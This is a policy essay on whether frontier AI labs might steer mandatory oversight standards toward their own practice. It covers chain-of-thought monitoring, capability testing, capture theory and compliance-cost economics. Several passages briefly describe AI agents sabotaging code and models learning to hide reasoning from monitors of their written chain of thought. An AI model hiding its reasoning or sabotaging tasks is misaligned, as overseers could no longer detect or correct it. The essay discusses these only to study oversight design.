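# Frontier AI Labs and the Writing of Mandatory Oversight Standards

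## How a company's safety practice can become a legal requirement

Some governments have begun to require frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish how they manage the risks and report serious incidents. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These legal duties, or mandates, rarely define adequate oversight. Someone has to define it in a code, a technical standard or an agency's rule, and many of the people who know most about overseeing frontier models work for the companies that the rule will bind.

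Critics fear that the labs will steer mandatory oversight standards toward methods they already use, that smaller competitors will bear most of the cost, and that the law will keep requiring one method after better ones exist. Others reply that current practice is the best starting point available, and that companies lobbying on AI more often want weaker rules than higher barriers to entry. To judge between these views, readers need to know roughly what labs do now and how the law can come to require it.

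### What labs already do

An oversight method is a technique for checking or correcting what a model does, in training or in use. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. In a later variant, another AI model does much of the comparing, guided by a list of written principles. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, showed that such principles can replace some of the constant human judgement.

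Labs use feedback to shape models during training, and they also monitor models at work, especially agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision. Many models write out their reasoning before they act (the "chain of thought"), and a monitor can check that text for signs of trouble. The monitor is typically another frontier model, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI lists this kind of monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review by AI agents. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs.

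Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to find out what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it went wrong by itself. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) describes the usual forms: benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. A lab uses the results in its safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In Anthropic's framework, as the paper describes it, test results set a model's safety level, which determines the safeguards.

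Labs can also let outsiders check their work. A survey in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) shows that how much these third-party evaluators see varies enormously. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard whose auditors check that a company has management processes for AI. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist for evaluators, covers their independence and their access to the AI system, but does not require access to the system's code or to the people who built it. Brundage and colleagues proposed a far more demanding four-level scale in 2026. From its second level up, auditors get deep access for months and may interview staff.

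### Why no method is settled

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human feedback and Constitutional AI both rely on people evaluating a model's output, which they may not understand. A reviewer who cannot follow a long program cannot tell whether it is correct or only looks correct. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work when reviewers cannot understand the output.

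Researchers have proposed several oversight protocols. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling uses AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, in a hierarchy that ends in human judgement. Process supervision rewards each correct step of reasoning instead of only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds the evidence for debate mostly theoretical. Process supervision has good results in mathematics, where a checker can verify each step, but open-ended work seldom has steps that can be checked this way. The review concludes that ranking the three for agents in real use would be premature. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also finds it uncertain whether such proposals work on research tasks where people struggle to judge the result. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported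 no documented case of a frontier lab using these protocols in production.

Monitoring of models' written reasoning is used in production, but it may stop working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in it but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives two reasons to take that warning seriously. Better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. The study used imperfect proxies, but it concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

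Capability tests also have problems. Paskov and colleagues note that rewording a benchmark's questions can change the result substantially. They cite Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, which measured how readily the model complied with harmful requests but didn't account for users' ability to remove its safeguards cheaply. In late 2024 they found no standards for doing such tests well.

### From practice to pledge to law

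A safety practice usually starts inside a company, for the company's own reasons, and then becomes a public promise. Leading labs made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Around a summit in Seoul in spring 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds of intolerable risk and to check whether their models crossed them. Safety frameworks spell out these promises in detail. But a company can rewrite its promise at any time, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that when one lab weakens its standards, competition gives the others a reason to follow.

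Legislators who want to move from voluntary pledges to law can build on the safety frameworks that companies have already written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) names the EU and California as jurisdictions whose rules refer to these frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require them. The findings in California's statute, SB 53 (2025), describe frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. The law requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

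A duty like California's binds a lab to its own document but does not bind competitors to it. Making one company's practice mandatory for every company requires a further legal mechanism.

The most direct route is incorporation by reference. A US agency cites a document that someone else has published, and the document becomes part of the agency's rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference Handbook* (2023) recommends the technique as a way for agencies to rely on voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own. An archived Federal Register page says that the purpose is mainly to make privately developed technical standards enforceable, and that the incorporated text has the force of law. If an industry body published a standard for monitoring AI agents and an agency incorporated it, every developer under the rule would have to comply with the standard,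 even though no official had drafted it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to let agencies start formal standard-setting for AI, and its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) suggests that the standards could draw on best practices emerging from industry commitments.

Europe relies more on a presumption of compliance. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a developer of the riskiest general-purpose models is presumed to meet the duties covered by a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal) if it follows that standard. Following the standard is voluntary, but a developer that follows neither a harmonised standard nor an approved code must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", with no certainty of success. The EU's existing Code of Practice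 for general-purpose AI can help a company demonstrate compliance but carries no presumption, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Article 56 of the Act allows the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. California has a similar but narrower rule for incident reporting, under which a developer that meets a federal standard designated by the state counts as meeting the state's own.

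The link between company practice and law is loosest when the law doesn't name a specific document. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", and SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to incorporating "industry-consensus best practices". Under such wording, what the law requires can change as leading companies change their practices. If the three largest labs all adopt some form of monitoring, a regulator deciding what counts as the state of the art will probably look to them, even if nobody lobbied for it. The same wording can also leave each company to its own judgement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that the EU code prescribes no particular evaluation methods or mitigation techniques. Companies choose measures they consider appropriate or in line with the state of the art,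 and justify the choice.

### One rule written two ways

How far any of these links favours existing practice depends on what the rule at the end of it demands. Suppose a government worries that an AI agent writing a company's software might sabotage it. It could adopt this invented rule:

> Developers shall have a second AI model read the written reasoning of every coding agent, and a person shall review each flagged session within one day.

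That is a design standard, a rule that says which method a company must use. A performance standard for the same danger says what result the company must reach:

> Developers shall show that their oversight catches at least 95 of every 100 acts of sabotage that an independent tester plants.

A lab that already monitors written reasoning satisfies the design standard on the day it takes effect. A developer whose model does most of its reasoning without writing it down cannot, even if it has a better way to catch sabotage, such as a tool that reads the model's internal activity. Both could meet the performance standard. But someone must choose the figure of 95 and build the test, and if the planted sabotage always leaves traces in written reasoning, the test will favour the same method that the design standard names. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, uses an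 example from a 1988 court case to show how similar the two kinds of standard can be, since requiring that a driver can see in the dark is not very different from requiring that a car have lights.

Design standards are easier to enforce because an inspector only has to check that the company uses the method. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) accepts that specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies certainty. But it warns that rules as specific as a requirement to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) is sceptical of both design and performance standards. It argues that general-purpose models have too many uses for a single prescription to fit, and that regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce performance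 standards.

They prefer management-based regulation, which requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan and carry it out. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on safety rules in hazardous industries, points out that such rules leave the choice of technology to the company but are still prescriptive about how it manages itself. Laws that require safety frameworks are mostly of this type. The text of these laws doesn't specify an oversight method, so a lab that wants its own method required would have to get it in through the standards and "best practice" clauses that fill in the detail. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with high-level principles, with regulators closely watching how companies apply them, and probably moving toward specific rules over time. If governments take that advice, much of the contest over which methods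 to require is still to come.

### The argument in five premises

The critics fear a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shifts regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Their argument rests on five premises. Each could be false even if the others are true, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **A standard near current practice costs incumbents little and entrants more.** A lab that already runs a monitoring system has paid for the staff and the software. An entrant, meaning a developer trying to enter or grow in the labs' market, has to start from nothing. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be unable to comply at all with a duty to monitor use, because the model runs on other people's machines. The premise would be in trouble if the rules exempted smaller developers, if entrants could buy compliance cheaply from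 a supplier, or if the standard forced expensive changes on the labs themselves.

2. **Incumbents have the access to write it.** Access here covers seats on committees, staff time to fill them, and information that officials lack. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) doubts that regulators will ever have the capacity to tell companies exactly how to design and train their algorithms, which suggests that any text so specific would lean on company knowledge. Evidence against the premise would be drafting processes in which independent experts hold the pen, government bodies able to test frontier models for themselves, or company submissions that drafters read and turned down.

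3. **Adopted texts do follow the labs' practice.** Resemblance is easy to find and proves less than it seems to. A drafter whom no company had ever contacted might also begin with what companies already do, for want of anything better. Steering means that influence moved the text closer to a lab's practice than it would otherwise have been, so the useful evidence lies in successive drafts and in who asked for which change. Provisions that the labs opposed and lost, or that made them alter what they were doing, would count against the premise, as would wording that drafters took from another industry.

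4. **The labs seek this, rather than simply weaker rules.** Influence that makes rules costlier for competitors than for the company seeking them is entrenchment. Influence that weakens the rules for everyone is dilution, which may be just as bad for the public but does nothing to keep entrants out. A lobbying record made up mainly of requests for delay, narrower duties or fewer audits would point to dilution. So would support for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, where the federal law put little in its place. A single company can do both at different times, or in different capitals, which makes this premise harder to test than it looks.

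5. **Once adopted, the method is hard to replace.** Lock-in occurs when a method persists because switching is costly, even though a better one exists. Auditors train in it, companies build software around it, and a regulator who has approved it once has little reason to risk approving something else. Against this would count standards that their authors revise on schedule, and clauses allowing equivalent methods, provided that companies actually use those clauses and regulators accept the result. The most telling case would be a mandated oversight method that a regulator dropped when a better one came along.

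## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

The fear that frontier labs will shape oversight rules to suit themselves is a version of an argument economists have had for more than fifty years. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although nearly everyone now associates the idea with it.

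### What an industry wants from its regulator

Stigler treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. A government can give an industry money, keep new competitors out, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler reasoned that industries with political power usually prefer protection to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. One example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

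Consumers lose to producers despite far outnumbering them, because any one rule costs each consumer so little that few will bother to study it, while each producer stands to gain a great deal. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this idea to Mancur Olson, an economist who argued that small, compact groups organise more successfully than large ones. With only a handful of frontier labs, frontier AI is an unusually compact industry.

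Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. If interest groups shaped the limits, states should have allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railways carried freight mostly over long distances, since trucks competed mainly for short hauls. Stigler also expected higher limits in states with better roads. The limits for four-wheel trucks in 48 states fitted all three predictions, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for only about a quarter, and road quality had no statistically clear effect.

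This is decent evidence that the limits followed the interests of powerful groups, but weaker evidence that those groups obtained the limits, because the statistics don't record what anyone asked for. A legislature that cared only about protecting its roads would also have considered road quality. According to an essay on ProMarket, Stigler "overclaims" when he generalizes from cases like this to regulation as a whole.

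Stigler's article also describes a case in which regulation favoured small firms over large ones, relative to their size. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. Stigler explained this by arguing that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. If that holds for AI, entrants may do better in a legislature than their share of the industry suggests.

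Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, turned Stigler's account into a more general theory in 1976. Peltzman's regulator wants political support and has to get it from several groups at once. Let *p* be the price that the regulator allows and *π* the industry's profit, which depends on *p*. Support, *M*, falls when the price rises, because consumers resent it, and grows with profit, because producers are grateful. The regulator has no reason to change the price any further when

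*M*ₚ + *M*_π · *π*′(*p*) = 0

where *M*ₚ and *M*_π are the changes in support that follow a small rise in price and in profit. Since *M*ₚ is negative and *M*_π is positive, *π*′(*p*) has to be positive. In other words, profit would still grow if the regulator let the price go higher. The regulator stops before the industry has everything it wants, because the next increase would lose more support among consumers than it would win among producers.

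On Peltzman's account, an industry's influence is a matter of degree. An agency writing oversight rules for AI hears from frontier labs, makers of open-weight models, safety groups and angry voters, and a rule that gives the labs half of what they asked for is what his theory would predict. Peltzman has since cautioned that rules which do improve health or safety can still favour big companies, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports. Large drug firms, for example, cope more easily than small ones with the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective. So a rule may raise rivals' costs even if no one has captured the regulator.

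In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how a commercial interest and a moral one can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans on religious grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers also benefited because they gained customers when the legal shops closed. The two groups didn't have to talk to each other. In AI policy, safety advocates who sincerely want strict oversight could play the Baptists' part, and a lab that already meets the strict rule could play the bootleggers'. A single lab could also have both motives, which makes it very hard to establish why it supports a rule.

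### Capture without bad faith

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole argued in 1991 that an industry's power over its regulator comes from private information. In their model, a firm knows its own costs, an agency sometimes finds them out, and a legislature depends on what the agency reports. A firm with low costs profits when the legislature doesn't know this, so it has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet, and the more the secret is worth, the more it can offer. The legislature can respond by paying the agency to report honestly, or by choosing rules that make the secret less valuable. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) criticize Laffont and Tirole's book on regulation for offering no empirical tests of such models. They also think the models fit poorly with the kinds of capture that matter most in policy debates.

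The agency in that model knows the truth and hides it. Officials who write rules for AI may never learn the truth, in which case nobody needs to bribe them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites Laffont and Tirole, notes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

Companies can use information to shape a rule without anyone making a false statement. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Companies can set the agenda, for instance by proposing a default standard before officials have thought of one. They can manage information, releasing what helps them and withholding the rest. Or they can overload officials with more material than anyone has time to check.

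Suppose an official has to write a rule for overseeing AI agents that write software. The only people who have run such oversight at scale work at three labs, and all three labs use a second model to read the agent's written reasoning. Their engineers answer every question truthfully. After two months, the official knows a lot about how to set a monitor's alarm threshold, but no one in the room has thought to ask whether reading the written reasoning is the right approach.

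Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook. Wei and colleagues, drawing on research about financial regulation, list three ways this happens: officials identify with the industry as a group, know its people socially, or look up to them. One reason to expect this, according to *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on competing private regulators for AI, is that the people qualified to work for a regulator are often also qualified to work for the companies, and they can fall into group-think about what the risks are. An official who used to work at a lab may sincerely recommend the lab's methods.

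Metcalf (2025) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture, and Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a similar case about technology law in general. Large technology companies gain a lot from rules that favour them, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, and agencies without enough expertise turn to the industry for guidance. Technology also changes quickly, so lawmakers have to guess where it is going. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law, such as contract law and liability for harm.

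The argument that capture happens is more convincing than the argument that governments should therefore abandon regulation. If officials know too little, a government can hire people who know more, and Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models itself. Carpenter and Moss think that capture is real but that governments can often limit it, and they object to calls to abandon a regulation merely because capture is suspected. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) likewise concludes that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses.

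### What would count as proof

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research distinguishes a broad meaning of regulatory capture from a narrow one. In the broad sense, capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. In the narrow sense, it is the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad sense covers too much to be useful for judging oversight standards, because it would include a lab that persuaded an agency to correct a mistake.

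Carpenter and Moss wanted a testable definition of regulatory capture. In their introduction, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they define it as industry repeatedly directing regulation, either in the law or in its application, away from the public interest and toward its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove capture, an accuser therefore has to say what the public interest was, show that the rule moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and did something capable of causing it.

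Most accusations of regulatory capture fall well short of proving it. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railway president in 1892 advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had set up a federal railway commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that railways captured the commission, but it proves only that one interested observer expected them to.

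Carpenter and Moss discuss another example that is closer to the worry about AI. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust after they had met it. He presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also stay in place out of inertia, because the American system makes any change difficult, or because the public likes them. A lab that defends an oversight rule after paying to comply with it would look like Viscusi's textile firms, and the same alternative explanations would be possible.

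Defining the public interest may be the hardest part. On ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking to statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Policy is then captured if it serves the industry at the expense of the statute's purpose. This test works fairly well for a technical standard written under an existing law. For example, the EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. One can therefore ask whether a standard under the Act lets a company comply without addressing such a risk, or rules out a method that would reduce the risk just as well. The test works badly if companies also shaped the statute. Where there is no statute yet, people disagree about the goal. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different answers, and only preventing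 harm came up in most of the interviews.

To show that industry influence changed a rule, one needs some idea of what the rule would have been without it. An early draft can serve as a baseline, as can a comparable rule from a place where the industry had less influence. Without a baseline, a critic can always imagine a better rule and attribute the difference to lobbying.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent. If officials absorb the labs' outlook from former colleagues, and nobody at the labs set out to achieve this, the result is not capture under that definition, however bad the rule. It may still be steering, and it would harm the public just as much. But it would need a different remedy, because disclosing lobbyists' meetings does not change an outlook that officials already share with the labs.

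Capture also comes in degrees. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter call it "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional" and distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has made the regulation worse but it still does more good than harm. An oversight standard that slightly favors the largest labs could easily be a case of weak capture, and the sensible response would then be to keep it and amend it.

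### Three motives for the same rule

Suppose an agency adopts the hypothetical rule from the previous section, which requires developers to have a second AI model read the written reasoning of every coding agent. A lab that already does exactly this proposed the wording, and the agency cannot tell why the lab proposed it.

Perhaps the lab's engineers had tried several methods, found that this one caught the most sabotage and recommended it in good faith. The rule saves the lab money because the lab has nothing new to build. But if no better method was available, the rule has not moved away from the public interest, and there is no capture. If a better method did exist and the engineers had never heard of it, the agency has made a poor rule on sincere advice.

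Or perhaps the lab's policy staff knew that a competitor had a better tool for catching sabotage, and proposed the rule because the competitor's model wrote down too little of its reasoning to comply. If the agency would otherwise have accepted the competitor's tool, this case meets all three parts of the proof: the public loses a better method, the rule has moved toward the lab's interest, and the lab intended this and acted to bring it about.

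The most likely case may be a lab with both motives. The safety team believes in reading written reasoning, the policy team has noticed that the rule would hurt the competitor, and they sign the same letter. It is more useful to ask whether the lab would have made the same proposal if it had hurt no rival, and whether the agency would have written a better rule without the lab's proposal, than to ask which motive was the real one. That last question probably can't be settled, because the people involved may not know the answer.

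In every version, the agency publishes the same sentence, the lab saves the same amount and the competitor has the same trouble, so neither the rule's text nor its effects would distinguish the cases. That is the main objection to Stigler's method of inferring why a rule exists from who gained by it. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the lab's own test results or its emails about the competitor. The lab's reaction to a compromise would be especially informative, for example a clause that let developers use any method at least as effective as the required one. A lab that wanted to keep its competitor out would have to fight the clause, while a lab that only wanted good oversight would have little reason to, although it might worry that weaker developers would abuse the exception.

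Sometimes a rule's wording does reveal the motive behind it. Stigler mentions that Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Serving a second station doesn't make a truck do more damage to the road, but it does put the truck in competition with the railway, and it is hard to think of any other reason for the distinction. A clause in an AI standard that burdened one company's competitors and had no conceivable bearing on safety would be similar evidence. A requirement to monitor written reasoning is not such a clause, because it has an obvious safety purpose.

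### What studies of AI policy have found

Researchers have only recently begun to study corporate influence on AI policy systematically. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, most of them in the United States. The experts included academics, two current or former congressional staffers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

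| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Officials' respect for industry expertise or status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the channel most relevant to oversight standards. Some of the experts worried that companies' own announcements, such as Anthropic's safety framework and the 2023 White House commitments, in effect set the agenda for regulation. One former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new compliance costs while their competitors have to meet the same standard.

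Most of the experts interviewed feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One said that AI companies were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, a reason that has become much weaker since early 2024. The other thought that such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run costs billions of dollars. Most of the experts did not believe that capture had already happened in US policy on general-purpose AI.

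Interviews like these are good for finding out how influence works, since much of it happens at dinners and in private meetings that leave no public record, but they are a poor way to measure it. The table counts how many experts thought a channel important, and experts can be wrong or repeat what other experts say. The sample was small and not random, and it included no one then working at a lab, who could have described a lab's intentions from the inside. The interviews establish only that an informed person finds the former staffer's theory plausible.

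*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and political donations to hype about the technology, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

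The total depends heavily on which articles are read, and also on who codes them. Lobbying appears in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Two researchers coded each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable method, but another team could reach quite a different total.

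The list is also much wider than Carpenter and Moss's definition. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common category was evasion of the law, such as alleged breaches of copyright, privacy or antitrust rules. Ignoring a law may do serious harm, but it does not change what a regulator writes. Two of the 27 mechanisms concern standard-setting, either in consortia that exclude other interested parties or through a dominant market position, and neither was among the ten most common. This is weak evidence that steering is rare, because reporters seldom follow the drafting of technical standards.

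News stories can establish facts such as an official taking a job with a company or holding shares in one, but they rarely show whether the wording of a rule changed as a result. Birhane and colleagues accept this limitation and say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which is more than a count of news reports can support.

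*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments submitted to US agencies on 40 proposals and requests for information related to AI. Agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and they often ask for comments earlier, while they are still gathering information. If companies were capturing agencies by flooding them with technical evidence, the companies' comments should have contained a lot of it.

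In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Businesses were also not unusual in citing themselves. According to the paper's discussion, business commenters refer most often to their own research, but in its figures universities do so far more. Thirty-eight organisations of several types produced more than half of all the self-citations.

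Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of capture through information. That seems right, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A lab that explains how its own monitoring system works gives the agency information that no university could, and it need not cite anything. A company can also save its most persuasive material for a private meeting. The study did not look at whether comments changed any rules, partly because many of the requests have not led to rules yet.

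Earlier research on other kinds of regulation is mixed on that last step. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies answer such comments to protect themselves in court. An agency that discusses a lab's proposal at length may therefore be preparing to reject it.

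## Compliance costs as a barrier to smaller developers

An oversight rule gives a lab an advantage over its competitors only if it hurts them more than it hurts the lab. Critics expect rules modelled on the labs' current practice to do this, since the labs have already paid for that practice and newcomers haven't. The economic argument is sound, but whether it applies to current laws depends on what compliance costs and who has to comply.

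### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways for a large company to beat smaller ones. It can cut its prices below cost and wait for them to give up, which antitrust lawyers call predatory pricing. The large company then loses money faster than the smaller ones do, and earns it back only later, if at all. It can instead raise the smaller companies' costs. They then produce less, and the large company can immediately raise its price or take their customers, even if none of them goes out of business.

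Supplier boycotts, advertising races and regulations can all raise rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman write that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator". A large company may even accept higher costs itself to put rivals at a disadvantage. In one case they mention, an industry-wide wage agreement raised labour costs for everyone but hurt small firms more, because they relied on labour while large firms relied on machinery.

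Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms, which sell as much as they profitably can at the going price. A rule raises costs for all of them. The dominant firm gains if the price at which it can sell its present output rises by more than its own average cost:

Δ*p* > Δ*AC*

The rise in price depends on what happens to the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. It follows from Salop and Scheffman's set-up that

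Δ*p* = Δ*MC* / (1 + *ε* / ((1 − *σ*) · *ε*ₛ))

where Δ*MC* is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost, *σ* is the dominant firm's market share, *ε* measures how strongly buyers react to price, and *ε*ₛ measures how strongly the small firms' output does. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, *ε* is 1 and *ε*ₛ is 2. The price then rises by half as much as the small firms' marginal cost, so the rule pays if it adds more than twice as much to their marginal cost as to the dominant firm's average cost. If buyers would walk away at the slightest increase, the price can't rise, and the rule is simply an expense.

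Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. Much of the cost of complying with AI oversight is fixed. A safety framework, for example, costs about the same to write whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed cost doesn't change what a rival spends to serve one more customer, so a rival that stays in business has no new reason to raise its prices. The incumbent therefore gains mainly if the rival leaves the market or never enters.

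### A worked example

Suppose a regulator scores every developer's oversight and requires a minimum score. (All numbers are invented.) Complying costs $5m a year, plus $4m for each point by which a developer's score falls short of the minimum. A leading lab already scores 8, while an entrant scores 3 and earns $15m a year before compliance costs. If the entrant left the market, the lab would gain $100m.

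| Required score | Entrant's cost | Entrant's choice | Lab's cost | Lab's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $9m | Stays | $5m | −$5m |
| 6 | $17m | Leaves | $5m | +$95m |
| 8 | $25m | Leaves | $5m | +$95m |
| 10 | $33m | Leaves | $13m | +$87m |

The entrant breaks even at a required score of 5.5, where compliance costs exactly the $15m it earns. The lab benefits equally from any requirement above 5.5 and up to 8.

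The lab therefore doesn't need the rule to copy its own practice. A requirement of 6 gets rid of the entrant just as surely as a requirement of 8, so a close match between a standard and a lab's practice is a poor test of whether the lab was trying to keep anyone out. The lab would rather have no rule than a mild one, because at 4 it pays $5m and gets nothing, but it would rather have a strict rule than none. Someone who saw it oppose a weak bill and support a strong one might easily take this for principle. It would even accept a requirement of 10, which forces it to improve, because the improvement costs $8m and keeping the entrant out is worth much more.

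If the rule exempts the entrant, the entrant pays nothing and stays in the market, whatever score the rule requires. The lab loses $5m at any requirement up to 8 and $13m at 10, so its best outcome is no rule. It no longer has a motive to use the rule to keep the entrant out, and if it lobbies out of self-interest, it will lobby to weaken the rule. A lab that supports a strict rule with an exemption for small companies may have selfish reasons, but shutting out those companies can't be one of them.

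Suppose there is a second large lab, which scores 5. It sells to different customers, so the entrant's exit is worth only $10m to it. Without the exemption, a requirement of 6 would cost the second lab $9m, for a net gain of $1m, while a requirement of 8 would cost it $17m, for a net loss of $7m. Both large labs gain from a requirement of 6, but only the leading lab wants 8, and the second lab will oppose it. "Big AI companies" is therefore too broad a category for predicting who will support a rule.

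The second lab also competes with the leading one. If the cost of reaching 8 makes the second lab drop a product or delay its next model, the leading lab benefits and now has a reason to prefer 8 to 6. An exemption for small companies doesn't remove this motive, because the second lab isn't small.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the rule is good, because that also depends on whether the safety it provides outweighs the harm of a barrier to entry. Perhaps the entrant's weak oversight was dangerous and the public is better off without it.

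### What compliance is likely to cost

The hypothetical entrant leaves the market because compliance costs more than it earns. Published estimates of compliance costs for general-purpose AI models are far lower than that, though none of them is very good.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted binding rules, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in 2023, before the text of the EU AI Act was final. It estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version then under negotiation, a draft article from the European Parliament. The estimate covered an internal testing team of five people for at least three months on San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, and documentation together with a quality management system.

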